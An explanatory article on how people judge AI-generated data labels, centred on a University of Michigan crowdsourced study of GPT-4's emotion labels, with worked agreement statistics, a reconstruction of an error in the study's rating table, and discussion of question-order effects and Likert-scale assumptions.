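# How people judge AI-generated labels: confidence questions, accuracy ratings and forced choice

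## Labels, evaluators and the three questions

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning categories or short descriptions to pieces of data so that people can count them, study them or train software on them. A label might be "spam" for an email, "benign" for a scan or "anger" for a comment. The annotator is the person or model that produces the label. For a long time annotators were people, often crowd workers whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task. More recently, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which can label thousands of items for a few dollars. It is harder than it sounds to establish whether these models label as well as people do.

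Emotion labels show why. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had raters sort 58,000 Reddit comments into 27 emotions plus "neutral". Such a list of permitted answers is called a label space, and theirs distinguishes between similar emotions. "Annoyance" means mild anger or irritation, "anger" means strong displeasure or antagonism, and "disappointment" means sadness or displeasure at unmet hopes.

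Suppose someone comments, "Third time this year they've cancelled on the morning of the show." A person labels the comment "annoyance", and a language model labels it "anger, disappointment". Which label is better?

The two answers differ in how many labels they use as well as which ones. GoEmotions is a multilabel task, so an annotator may give one comment several labels, though 83% of the comments have just one. In a single-label task, the annotator must pick exactly one. ISEAR, an older collection of personal reports on emotional events, works this way and offers seven emotions. These don't include "annoyance" or "disappointment", so with ISEAR's labels both annotators would probably have chosen "anger", and their disagreement would have gone unnoticed.

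### Scoring a model against people

The usual way to score a model is to treat the human labels as an answer key and count how often the model reproduces them. Researchers call the labels gold when they trust the key. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that proper gold labels come from expert consensus or extensive quality control, but because experts are expensive, researchers commonly use the pooled answers of several ordinary annotators instead. A common score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found). The model scores zero on the cancelled show because the key contains "annoyance" and the model did not write that word, even though annoyance is by definition a mild form of anger.

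A deeper problem with scoring models against human labels is that a model that copies every label, mistakes included, gets a perfect score, while one that corrects a mistake loses marks. Calderon and colleagues argue that accuracy, F1 and similar measures can show whether a model matches people, but not whether it is a better alternative. They propose setting aside one human annotator at a time and testing whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does. A model can outperform a person on this test, but other people's labels are still the standard, so if most annotators share a misreading, the model scores best by repeating it.

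A model's score also depends a good deal on whose labels make up the key. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which used 200 quotations and a set of 20 labels, the same labels from the model Llama had an average F1 of .44 against the majority votes of crowd workers and .62 against GPT-4's labels.

### When the two labels differ

When a person and a model give different labels, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or both labels may be reasonable. There is evidence of all three.

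In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets in which human annotators had marked whether one text is factually consistent with another. They had a group of language models relabel 160 items from each. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts from the research team judged the item again without seeing either answer, then discussed any disagreements between themselves. The experts found the original human label wrong on 6% to 21% of the items, depending on the dataset. The human label was wrong in about 28% of the disagreements with the models in one dataset and about 62% in another, and the models were wrong in the rest. Scoring the models against the original labels would have counted all of these disagreements as model errors.

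Two experts can usually settle a disagreement about factual consistency by discussing it, but disagreements about emotion are harder to settle. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the individual votes behind GoEmotions and found that all of a comment's annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the texts. For 6.3%, no two annotators shared a label. The study compares people with four newer models without treating either side's labels as the truth, which seems right for data like these. For instance, three of the models chose "annoyance" more often than people did, but the counts alone don't show whose choices were better.

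Some of this human disagreement is carelessness, and *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate it from honest difference. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. A month or more later, the same four judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of the reasons for it. Annotators stood by 89% of what they had written. Without the errors, items still had an average of 1.5 different labels. The researchers chose items from a collection already known for disagreement, so that average is weak evidence about data in general, but the study shows that two people can label the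 same item differently and both stand by their labels on review.

For the cancelled show, the difference between "annoyance" and "anger, disappointment" could be a mistake by either side or no mistake. Counting matches can't show which it is, so somebody has to look at both labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) also separates the reasons why an item can fit more than one label, such as vague instructions or too little information in the item.

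### Asking a separate group of people

An evaluator is a person who judges labels that others have produced. It is best to use different people as evaluators and annotators, since an annotator who compares their own label with a rival has a stake in the result. In a blind comparison, evaluators see the item and both labels, with the labels in random order, and aren't told which label came from a person and which from an AI.

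In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), three co-authors read 20 essays, each with two scores for how much empathy it expressed, one from a model and one from crowd workers, and picked the score that fitted better. The majority picked the model's score for 18 of the 20. This is weak evidence, because the essays were the ones on which the two scores differed most, and three co-authors are not a random sample of readers. The assessors also only chose between the scores, so a reader can't tell whether the ones they picked were good or just less bad than the others.

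Asking more than one question fills that gap. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, a University of Michigan study of GPT-4's emotion labels that first appeared in December 2024, put three questions to every evaluator. In plain form they are:

- Do you feel confident that you can describe the emotion in this text? (yes, no or maybe)
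- How accurately does each label reflect the writer's emotion? (a score for each label, from 1 for totally inaccurate to 7 for totally accurate)
- If you had to choose one of the two labels, which would you agree with more?

The confidence question appears to measure the item rather than the labels. An evaluator who answers "no" about the cancelled show is reporting that the comment is hard to interpret, regardless of its labels. (In other studies, the confidence question asks evaluators how sure they are of their own answer.) The accuracy rating appears to measure how well a label fits on its own, so both labels can score well, or both badly. The third question is a forced choice, with no option for a tie or for "both". It appears to measure which label is better, but not how good either one is. The percentage of choices that went to one source is called its preference share.

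Suppose one evaluator gives "annoyance" a 6 and "anger, disappointment" a 5, and chooses "annoyance". A second gives them 2 and 1 and also chooses "annoyance". Their forced choices are identical, but the first evaluator thinks the person and the model both did fine, while the second thinks neither did. A third evaluator gives both labels a 6 and must still choose one, and it is not obvious what that choice measures.

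### Agreement beyond luck

Evaluators disagree just as annotators do, so a preference share is more informative when readers know how much the evaluators agreed. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two evaluators gave the same answer. It overstates agreement when one answer is common, because two evaluators who both usually give that answer will often match by chance.

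Chance-corrected agreement removes the luck. The best-known version for two judges is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which the judges agreed and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means they agreed less than chance would produce.

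Say two evaluators each make a forced choice on 100 comments:

| | Second evaluator chose the model's label | Second evaluator chose the person's label |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator chose the model's label | 68 | 12 |
| First evaluator chose the person's label | 12 | 8 |

The two evaluators agreed on 68 + 8 = 76 of the 100 comments, so Pₒ is 0.76. Each chose the model's label 80 times. If they had chosen at random at that rate, both would have picked the model's label 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and the person's label 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. If each evaluator had split their choices evenly between the two sources, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 76 matches would have given a kappa of 0.52.

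In practice, kappa for emotion labels can be low. Demszky and colleagues drew two raters' answers at random for each comment and computed kappa for each emotion. "Gratitude" reached 0.75, presumably because grateful people tend to say thank you. "Anger" came to 0.31, "annoyance" to 0.19 and "disappointment" to 0.18. Those last three are the labels in dispute over the cancelled show, and human raters agreed on them only modestly more than chance would predict, even with definitions and examples.

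Cohen's kappa applies to two judges who both answer every item. In crowd studies, each worker usually sees only some of the items, so many researchers use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of judges and missing answers. It is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can also choose how much weight to give each disagreement. With squared differences on the seven-point scale, ratings of 6 and 7 are 1 apart, while ratings of 1 and 7 are 36 apart. For multilabel data, a distance called MASI gives partial credit when two sets of labels overlap. Using MASI, Weber-Genzel and colleagues got an alpha of 0.35 for their raw labels, 0.50 after dropping labels rejected by the annotators who had assigned them, and 0.69 when they kept only labels that the other annotators endorsed.

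*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) follows earlier work in treating high agreement as necessary but not sufficient for good labels. James adds that crude or biased guidelines can raise agreement, and that low agreement may simply reflect an ambiguous item.

### Perceived quality, correctness and usefulness

A label's perceived quality is what evaluators think of it. The accuracy rating and the forced choice both directly record only perceived quality, even though the rating uses the word "accurately". Researchers can easily confuse perceived quality with two other things they might want to know.

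One of the three questions is whether a label is correct. An emotion label is arguably correct if it names what the writer felt, and only the writer can say what that was. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues recruited 123 social media users, who supplied 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each. Six outsiders and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers' labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, for both people and models. The models came closer overall, with an average F1 of .40, against .32 for outsiders who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and .28 for outsiders who did not. However, the writers' labels are only reports of what they felt, and some concerned posts that were months old.

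Annoyance seems easy to miss. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, lists mismatches between writers and outside annotators, including messages that the annotators judged neutral but whose writers reported annoyance.

Evaluators are outsiders too. If they all prefer "anger, disappointment" for the cancelled show, they may be right about what the writer felt, or they may all have mistaken indifference for anger. Their votes would be the same in either case. ISEAR is a partial exception among emotion datasets, because its writers set out to describe an occasion when they felt a particular emotion. Its human labels therefore have a claim to correctness that a Reddit rater's guess lacks, whatever evaluators think of them.

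The other target is usefulness, which depends on what the labels are for. They are often used to train a smaller model, and researchers can test how well they serve that purpose by training one on each set of labels and comparing the results. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels had an F1 score about 3 percentage points higher than classifiers trained on the same number of model labels. But the model had labelled 11,451 tweets for under a dollar, and training on all of them cut the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

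The order can flip when the difference in price is bigger. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, compared 25,000 labels from a GPT model, costing $29, with a set of human labels costing $316. The GPT labels produced the better classifier in three of four cases. Those classifiers also made more of their mistakes with high confidence, so a team that sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would catch fewer of the errors and might reasonably pay the $316 for human labels.

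## A crowdsourced test of GPT-4's emotion labels

Evaluators in the Michigan study, *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, chose GPT-4's label over the human one 62% of the time. But the same group had earlier scored GPT-4 the usual way, against human labels, and found it only about as good as BERT, a much smaller model that they had trained on human labels. They tested gpt-4-1106-preview, a version from November 2023 that is now several generations old, so newer models may do better or worse.

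### The texts, the labels and the evaluators

The texts came from ISEAR, GoEmotions and a third English dataset, SemEval. SemEval was built for a 2018 workshop and consists of tweets, each labeled with any number of eleven emotions, including none.

The human labels come from different kinds of people in each dataset. ISEAR's come from the writers themselves, who were from 27 countries. Crowd workers labelled the SemEval tweets. For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues used 82 raters, all native English speakers from India. Three raters labelled each comment, and two more were added if no two of the first three agreed on a label.

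The researchers showed GPT-4 no example answers. They told it to act as an emotionally intelligent and empathetic agent, gave it the dataset's list of emotions, and asked it to choose only those it was reasonably confident the writer had expressed. For the tweet "No man read the traffic properly!!!" it answered "anger, pessimism".

The researchers drew 500 texts from each dataset, favouring rarer emotions in SemEval and GoEmotions. GPT-4's content policy blocked 43 of the 1,500. To study disagreements, they also dropped every text on which the two sources gave exactly the same labels, which left 990 texts.

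Fifty-nine evaluators took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to participate in studies. All were adults living in the United States and native speakers of American English. Each judged 50 texts, and nearly every text had three evaluators, for a total of 2,948 evaluations. The average session took just under 21 minutes, or about 25 seconds to read each text and answer four questions about it (a confidence question, two ratings and a choice).

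Evaluators answered the confidence question before seeing the labels, then rated the labels, and finally made the forced choice. The wording differs slightly between these steps. The confidence question is about the emotion "expressed" in the text, the rating is about the writer's emotion, and in the forced choice evaluators pick the description they agree with more. An evaluator might think that the writer of the cancelled-show comment was privately heartbroken but that the words express only irritation, and it isn't obvious which label that evaluator should agree with.

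### What the evaluators answered

GPT-4's preference share was 60.7% on ISEAR, 58.2% on SemEval and 66.4% on GoEmotions. The ISEAR figure comes from only 124 texts, or about 370 choices, so the 2.5-point difference between ISEAR and SemEval could easily be noise.

Of the 59 evaluators, 53 chose GPT-4's label more often than the human one, three chose the human label more often, and three split evenly. This count adds little to the overall 62% figure. If every evaluator had a 62% chance of choosing GPT-4's label on each of their 50 texts, about 56 of the 59 would choose it more often than the human one. The count does rule out that the overall figure came from a few evaluators who strongly favored GPT-4.

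The ISEAR result is the strangest of the three, because the writers labelled their own feelings, yet evaluators preferred GPT-4's label in three choices out of five. GPT-4 labelled 260 of ISEAR's anger reports as sadness and only 27 of its sadness reports as anger, so perhaps many of the anger reports read as sad to an outsider. Li and colleagues found that outside readers often miss what writers report feeling, so GPT-4's share of the ISEAR choices probably reflects how plausible its labels look to readers more than how accurate they are.

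Evaluators answered "yes" to the confidence question 74% of the time, "no" 18.2% and "maybe" 7.7%. GoEmotions raters could tick a box for comments that were particularly difficult to label, and only 1.6% of comments were marked this way. The gap probably reflects differences between the two questions more than differences between the texts. The Michigan evaluators had to answer every time, whereas ticking the box was optional. Demszky and colleagues also told raters to choose "neutral" if they weren't certain that a comment expressed any emotion, so some of their doubt was recorded as "neutral". The Michigan sample also leaves out the texts on which people and GPT-4 gave identical labels, which were presumably easier.

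### An error in the rating table

On the seven-point scale, human labels got a rating of 3 or below in 24.3% of evaluations, compared with 15.1% for GPT-4's labels. The top rating of 7 went to 19.2% of human labels and 29.8% of GPT-4's.

The full table of ratings contains an error in both the December 2024 version and the journal version. Every evaluation includes one rating for each source, so each column should add up to 2,948, but the human column adds up to 3,055 and the GPT-4 column to 2,650.

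The error seems to be in the row for a rating of 6, which lists 704 human labels (23.9%) and 463 GPT-4 labels (15.4%). The same table breaks the ratings down by dataset, and the share of labels rated 6 ranges from 17.8% to 21.0% for humans and from 24.0% to 27.6% for GPT-4. Each overall share should fall within the range of its dataset shares, but neither does.

If the other six rows are right, the number of 6s must be whatever is left over:

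| Rating | Human labels | GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (totally inaccurate) | 217 | 98 |
| 2 | 245 | 155 |
| 3 | 255 | 193 |
| 4 | 491 | 364 |
| 5 | 577 | 498 |
| 6 (reconstructed) | 597 | 761 |
| 7 (totally accurate) | 566 | 879 |

The reconstructed row is 20.3% for people and 25.8% for GPT-4, both within the ranges for the separate datasets. Using these values, the mean ratings are about 4.7 for human labels and 5.3 for GPT-4's. These figures are reconstructions, not published results. Other cells may be slightly off too, since the percentages for the separate datasets add up to between 97.7% and 104.5% rather than 100%. The shares of ratings at 3 or below don't depend on the reconstructed row.

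A gap of 0.6 points is modest, though how large a preference share it should produce depends on how people turn ratings into choices. Most of the human labels that lost hadn't been rated badly. Human labels lost 62% of the choices, but evaluators gave them a 3 or below only 24.3% of the time. Even if all of those low-rated labels lost, about three in five of the losing human labels had been rated 4 or higher.

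### The texts that evaluators never saw

The 62% applies only to texts where people and GPT-4 gave different labels. A team that wants to know what would happen if it replaced its human labels with GPT-4's also needs to count the texts where the labels were identical, because nothing would change on those.

After the blocked texts are set aside, 1,457 remain, and the two sources gave identical labels on 467 of them, or 32%. Splitting the other 68% according to the evaluators' choices gives 42% for GPT-4 and 26% for people. The same sum for each dataset looks like this:

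| | Usable texts | GPT-4's label preferred | Human label preferred | Identical labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | 483 | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| SemEval | 488 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| GoEmotions | 486 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| All | 1,457 | 42% | 26% | 32% |

(The researchers' counts of differing texts for the three datasets add up to 1,000 and not 990, so at least one row is slightly off. The percentages are also shares of choices, which evaluators often split on a single text.)

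On ISEAR, GPT-4 named the writer's own emotion about three times in four, and the 60.7% applies only to the remaining quarter, where its label differed from the writer's. GPT-4's overall lead shrinks from 24 percentage points to 16. A team that needs a label for every text would also have to count the 43 blocked texts against GPT-4.

SemEval and GoEmotions have far fewer identical labels, partly because they allow several labels per text. The researchers treated any difference between two sets of labels as a disagreement, so "anger" against "anger, annoyance" counted as much as "anger" against "joy".

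In a smaller pilot, reported in *From Text to Emotion* (Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2024), four University of Michigan students judged only texts on which the human and GPT-4 label sets had nothing in common. Two students judged each text without knowing which label came from GPT-4, and they could say they were unsure. They preferred GPT-4's label on 62.3% of ISEAR texts, 68.2% of SemEval texts and 71.1% of GoEmotions texts.

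ISEAR allows only one label per text, so both studies counted disagreements on it in the same way, and GPT-4's share was nearly equal in the two (62.3% and 60.7%). On the datasets that allow several labels per text, its share fell by 10 points for SemEval and nearly 5 for GoEmotions. This pattern would be expected if evaluators found overlapping label sets hard to tell apart, which would bring their choices closer to an even split. The comparison is only suggestive, because the evaluators and the answer options also changed.

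Many of the label sets that the main study's evaluators had to choose between probably overlapped. In the pilot, the two sets shared at least one label for 217 of 500 GoEmotions texts. In the main study, they were identical for about 10% of GoEmotions texts. If the two samples are alike, the sets overlapped without matching for roughly a third of the texts.

The main study has some indirect evidence on whether the human labels that had nothing in common with GPT-4's were mostly mistakes, but it's hard to conclude much from it. The researchers removed all texts with such labels from GoEmotions' training data, which cut it from 42,287 texts to 16,592, and trained BERT on the rest. If the removed labels were mostly wrong, BERT should improve. Tested on the original human labels, its F1 score fell from 0.472 to 0.442, the same score as after training on 16,592 randomly selected texts, but its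 average recall across emotions rose from 0.465 to 0.499. The test labels also come from people and presumably contain the same sorts of mistake, so a better model could score lower on them.

### How much the evaluators agreed

The researchers report agreement only among evaluators who had said "yes" to the confidence question. On texts with two such evaluators, both chose the same source 59.2% of the time, and on texts with three, all three did so 40.5% of the time. The researchers call this agreement relatively low, and it looks even lower when compared with chance.

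Suppose every evaluator chose GPT-4's label with a probability of 0.62, regardless of the text. Two evaluators would then agree on 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of texts, and three would agree on 0.62³ + 0.38³ = 29%. Putting these into the formula for kappa gives

(0.592 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529) = 0.13 for pairs

(0.405 − 0.293) / (1 − 0.293) = 0.16 for groups of three

so kappa is somewhere near 0.15. This calculation borrows the 62% from all the evaluations, because the researchers give no separate share for confident ones. If confident evaluators leaned more strongly towards GPT-4, kappa would be lower.

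If thousands of people judged each text, the share choosing GPT-4's label would vary from text to text. A kappa of 0.15 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points in that share. For most texts, between 43% and 81% of people would choose GPT-4's label. Few texts have a clearly preferred label, and a different set of three evaluators would often reverse the verdict on a particular text. The average over all 2,948 choices is much steadier, although each evaluator made about 50 of them, so they carry less information than choices from 2,948 separate people would.

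The same weakness affects an analysis of which texts GPT-4 handles badly. The researchers took the majority vote on each text and looked for features of the text that predicted it. GPT-4's label lost the vote more often on texts with many "@" mentions, prepositions, question words and references to the future. But they started with 78 features, kept the ten that looked most promising, and tested those ten on the same texts. About four of the 78 would pass the usual test of significance by chance. The researchers say the data are too limited for a meaningful interpretation.

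Agreement can be low among researchers as well as crowd workers. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, three co-authors assessed scores for 20 essays. A majority favoured the model's score on 18 of them, but all three agreed on only eight. The model's scores received 46 of the 60 votes, and if each vote had independently favoured the model at that rate, all three would have agreed on about nine essays. The sample is very small, but there is no sign that the assessors agreed more often than they would have by chance.

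The agreement figures also can't show whether the confidence question works. If the question separates clear texts from ambiguous ones, evaluators who answered "no" or "maybe" should agree less often about the labels than those who answered "yes". The researchers give no agreement figure for unsure answers to compare with the 59.2% and 40.5%.

### Choosing straight after rating

Evaluators made their forced choice moments after rating both labels. Someone who has just given "annoyance" a 6 and "anger, disappointment" a 4 would look inconsistent if they then chose "anger, disappointment". The choice may therefore repeat the ratings when it should be a fresh judgement.

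*Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* says an assimilation effect occurs when earlier questions make later answers more similar to the earlier answers, and a contrast effect occurs when they make them less similar. An evaluator who wants to seem consistent is more likely to show an assimilation effect.

People can feel a strong urge to be consistent even when they are only guessing. Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, showed 395 online workers pairs of symbols from an ancient script and asked, for instance, which symbol meant an animal. The workers later saw the same pairs and said which symbol meant a non-living object. They never learned whether their guesses were correct, yet 88% of their later answers were consistent with their earlier ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

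Spiller points out two possible reasons for this consistency. A symbol might look like an animal to someone both times they see it, regardless of the first question, or answering the first question might influence the second answer. In a follow-up, half the participants got the questions in reverse order, and the results suggested that both may contribute.

Something similar happens in simple perception. In Luu and Stocker (2018), *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, people first categorized the orientation of a visual pattern and then estimated its exact angle. Their estimates were biased towards the category they had already chosen.

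An evaluator who thinks "annoyance" fits better will rate it higher and then choose it, which is fine. But if an evaluator has no settled view, a slightly higher rating, perhaps given on a whim, may decide their choice. This wouldn't create a preference for GPT-4, since the ratings came first and already favoured it, but it does mean that the ratings and the choices aren't independent evidence of that preference.

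The closest evidence on how large such an effect might be comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), in which 917 Prolific annotators labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five arrangements of the two questions. Annotators who labelled all their tweets for offensive language first found it in 59.0% of cases, compared with 54.4% for those who labelled them all for hate speech first. When both questions appeared in turn for each tweet, the order made almost no difference to offensive language (58.8% and 58.5%) and only a small one to hate speech (29.6% when first and 28.2% when second). GPT-4's lead over an even split was 12 points, so effects of this size wouldn't cancel it, though labelling tweets is a different task from choosing between labels.

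The order of the texts may matter too. Beck et al. (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgements change with the order in which they see the items, and each Michigan evaluator saw 50 texts in a row.

A simple check would be to have half the evaluators choose before they rate. Another would be to have different people do the rating and the choosing. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, reports that separate tasks reduce unwanted correlation between criteria but cost more.

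Researchers still often ask for ratings before a choice. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers rated the charts in each of 24 pairs one at a time, then saw both side by side and chose one or answered "Equal Preference", an option the Michigan evaluators didn't have. Earlier ratings can explain a forced choice least when both labels received the same rating.

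### Do long lists of emotions explain GPT-4's lead?

GPT-4's lead was largest on GoEmotions, which has the longest list of emotions. The researchers suggest that long lists put more strain on human annotators, who then make more mistakes, while GPT-4 is less affected.

The three datasets can't really test this. GPT-4's share was lower with SemEval's eleven emotions than with ISEAR's seven, and nobody picked the ISEAR labels from a list while reading someone else's text. That leaves SemEval and GoEmotions, which differ in many ways besides the length of the list. For example, American evaluators might read some Reddit comments differently from raters in India and prefer GPT-4's labels for that reason.

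The researchers therefore ran a follow-up that varied only the list of emotions people could choose from. Three groups of 29 people labelled the 486 usable GoEmotions texts, with each person labelling 50. One group chose from SemEval's eleven emotions and another from thirty, made by combining the SemEval and GoEmotions lists. For the last group, GPT-4 shortened the list of thirty for each text by removing the emotions it judged definitely absent. This cut more than 70% of the options and kept about 90% of the labels that the thirty-emotion group had settled on.

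| | Eleven emotions | Thirty emotions | Pre-filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts on which annotators felt restricted | 33.5% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Average confidence at the end of the session (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 6.17 | 6.31 |
| Average time per text | 18.0 seconds | 25.0 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The agreement measure is the Jaccard index, the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number that either of them used. If one writes "anger" and the other "anger, disappointment", the index is 1/2.

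Some of these results support the researchers' explanation. People given thirty emotions reported more mental demand than people given eleven, took 39% longer and agreed less. But they reported no significant difference in effort or frustration, and they finished more confident than the other group. The extra time may also just come from reading a longer list.

The lower agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The December 2024 version of *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that smaller sets of options tend to produce higher agreement, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If two people each picked one emotion at random, their average agreement would be 0.09 with eleven options and 0.03 with thirty. Chance agreement could therefore account for a good part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.20. It also raises the figure for the pre-filtered list,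 from which GPT-4 had already removed most of the options.

Strain is also different from tiredness, which builds up over time. One sign of tiredness is giving the same label repeatedly. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three annotators through successive batches of texts and found that their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. For two of them, long runs became more common from the fifth batch onward, when agreement fell most steeply. Kern and colleagues also suspected tiredness because models scored worse against offensive-language labels from annotators' second batch of 50, but they saw no similar drop for hate speech.

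The Michigan researchers report no such trend over a session, but their sessions were probably too short to show one, since fifty texts at 25 seconds each take about 21 minutes. At least three of the 82 GoEmotions raters labelled each of 58,000 comments, so they must have averaged more than 2,000 comments each. They may well have been tired, but the follow-up can't show it.

The pilot points to a different explanation, that readers like more detailed labels. Niu and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe each text's emotion in its own words and asked the students to compare this description with the label GPT-4 had picked from the list. The students preferred the free description on 65.4% of ISEAR texts, 73.8% of SemEval texts and 55.2% of GoEmotions texts. GPT-4 produced both the descriptions and the labels, so human error can't explain the preference. A long list lets an annotator be more specific,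 and GPT-4 may have done this more than the GoEmotions raters, who gave most comments a single label.

Evaluators could help decide between these explanations by comparing GPT-4's labels with the new human ones. If long lists cause mistakes, GPT-4 should have a bigger lead over people who chose from thirty emotions than over people who chose from eleven. The follow-up produced both sets of human labels for the same 486 texts, but the researchers measured only workload, agreement and how many suitable labels the filter kept.

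## What ratings and forced choices assume

In the Michigan study, people rated GPT-4's labels about 0.6 points higher on average and chose them in 62% of the forced choices. Whether those two results are consistent depends on how people turn their opinion of a label into a rating, such as a 5 or a 6, and how they turn their opinions of two labels into a choice.

### Averaging an ordered scale

The accuracy rating uses a Likert scale, named after Rensis Likert, the psychologist who introduced the method in 1932. The scale is ordinal, which means the answers are ranked but the distances between them are not fixed. A 6 is better than a 5 and a 5 is better than a 4, but the two steps may not be equal. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, such steps are equal by definition.

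Anyone who averages ratings treats the scale as an interval scale, with equal steps. Suppose one source gets a 5 on each of two comments and another gets a 3 and a 6. The first source has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. But the evaluator may save 6 for labels that are exactly right, so that the step from 5 to 6 is worth three ordinary steps. Counting that 6 as an 8 raises the second source's average to 5.5 and puts it ahead, even though the evaluator's opinions haven't changed.

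Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that nobody can verify that an evaluator sees the steps on a Likert scale as equal. They cite a survey of research on computer-generated text in which 31 of the 38 papers that used Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason.

The objection has less force when one source does better at every level of the scale. These are the shares of labels that got at least a given rating in the Michigan study, from the reconstructed distributions:

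| Rated at least | Human labels | GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 97% |
| 3 | 84% | 91% |
| 4 | 76% | 85% |
| 5 | 59% | 73% |
| 6 | 39% | 56% |
| 7 | 19% | 30% |

GPT-4 leads in every row, so it would have the higher average even if the steps between ratings were unequal, as long as all the evaluators had the same steps in mind. But unequal steps would make "0.6 points" hard to interpret.

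Whole-number ratings also force evaluators to round, even when the steps are equal, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose an evaluator's exact opinions run from 0 to 7 and they always round up. One source's labels are all worth 4.9, so each gets a 5. Half of another source's labels are worth 4.1 and half 5.1, so they get 5s and 6s. The first source's labels are better on average (4.9 against 4.6) but get a lower average rating (5 against 5.5).

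A reversal like this happens when rounding favors the worse source by more than the true gap between the two. Rounding can't favor either source by more than one point, so only sources of similar quality can be reversed. The Michigan gap of 0.6 is within that limit, but the human labels could be truly better only if rounding favored GPT-4's labels by more than 0.6 of a point on average. That is very unlikely when both sources have ratings spread over the whole scale.

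Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, to avoid the rounding. A finer scale only helps if raters use it, and AI raters often don't. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-3.3-70B scored political advertisements for negativity from 1 to 9, it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. On a 0–100 scale, models tend to pick multiples of 5 or 10. The researchers got better measurements by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which recovers some of the information lost in a single score. This method can't be used with crowd workers who give only a score, because it needs those probabilities.

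Crowding of ratings near the top of the scale has a similar effect. Someone who thinks both labels are excellent but one is slightly better may have to give both a 7, so the preference shows up only in the forced choice. Because 30% of GPT-4's labels are already rated 7, a better model has little room to score higher.

### Strict and generous evaluators

People also use the same scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of one person whose scores on a 0–100 scale all fall between 0 and 10 and another whose scores all fall between 90 and 100. If the strict person rated one source and the generous person rated the other, the difference between the sources' average ratings would mostly reflect how strictly each person rates.

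The Michigan design avoids this because every evaluator rated both labels for each text. A strict evaluator lowers both ratings, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. However, the design doesn't correct for how widely people spread their ratings. One evaluator might give the better label a 7 and the worse one a 1, while another who feels just as strongly gives them a 5 and a 3. The first gap is six points and the second is two, so the average gap gives more weight to people who prefer extreme ratings.

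A common fix is to subtract each person's mean rating and divide by their standard deviation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that this doesn't correct unequal steps between ratings and may fail when a person's ratings don't follow a bell curve. They draw on an earlier proof that the averages are comparable if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives those outcomes the same numbers. Researchers can get close to this by showing evaluators a correct and an incorrect example before each rating, which is feasible in translation. For the comment about the cancelled show, everyone would probably accept "joy" as the worst label, but people who disagree about whether the writer is annoyed or angry won't agree on the best.

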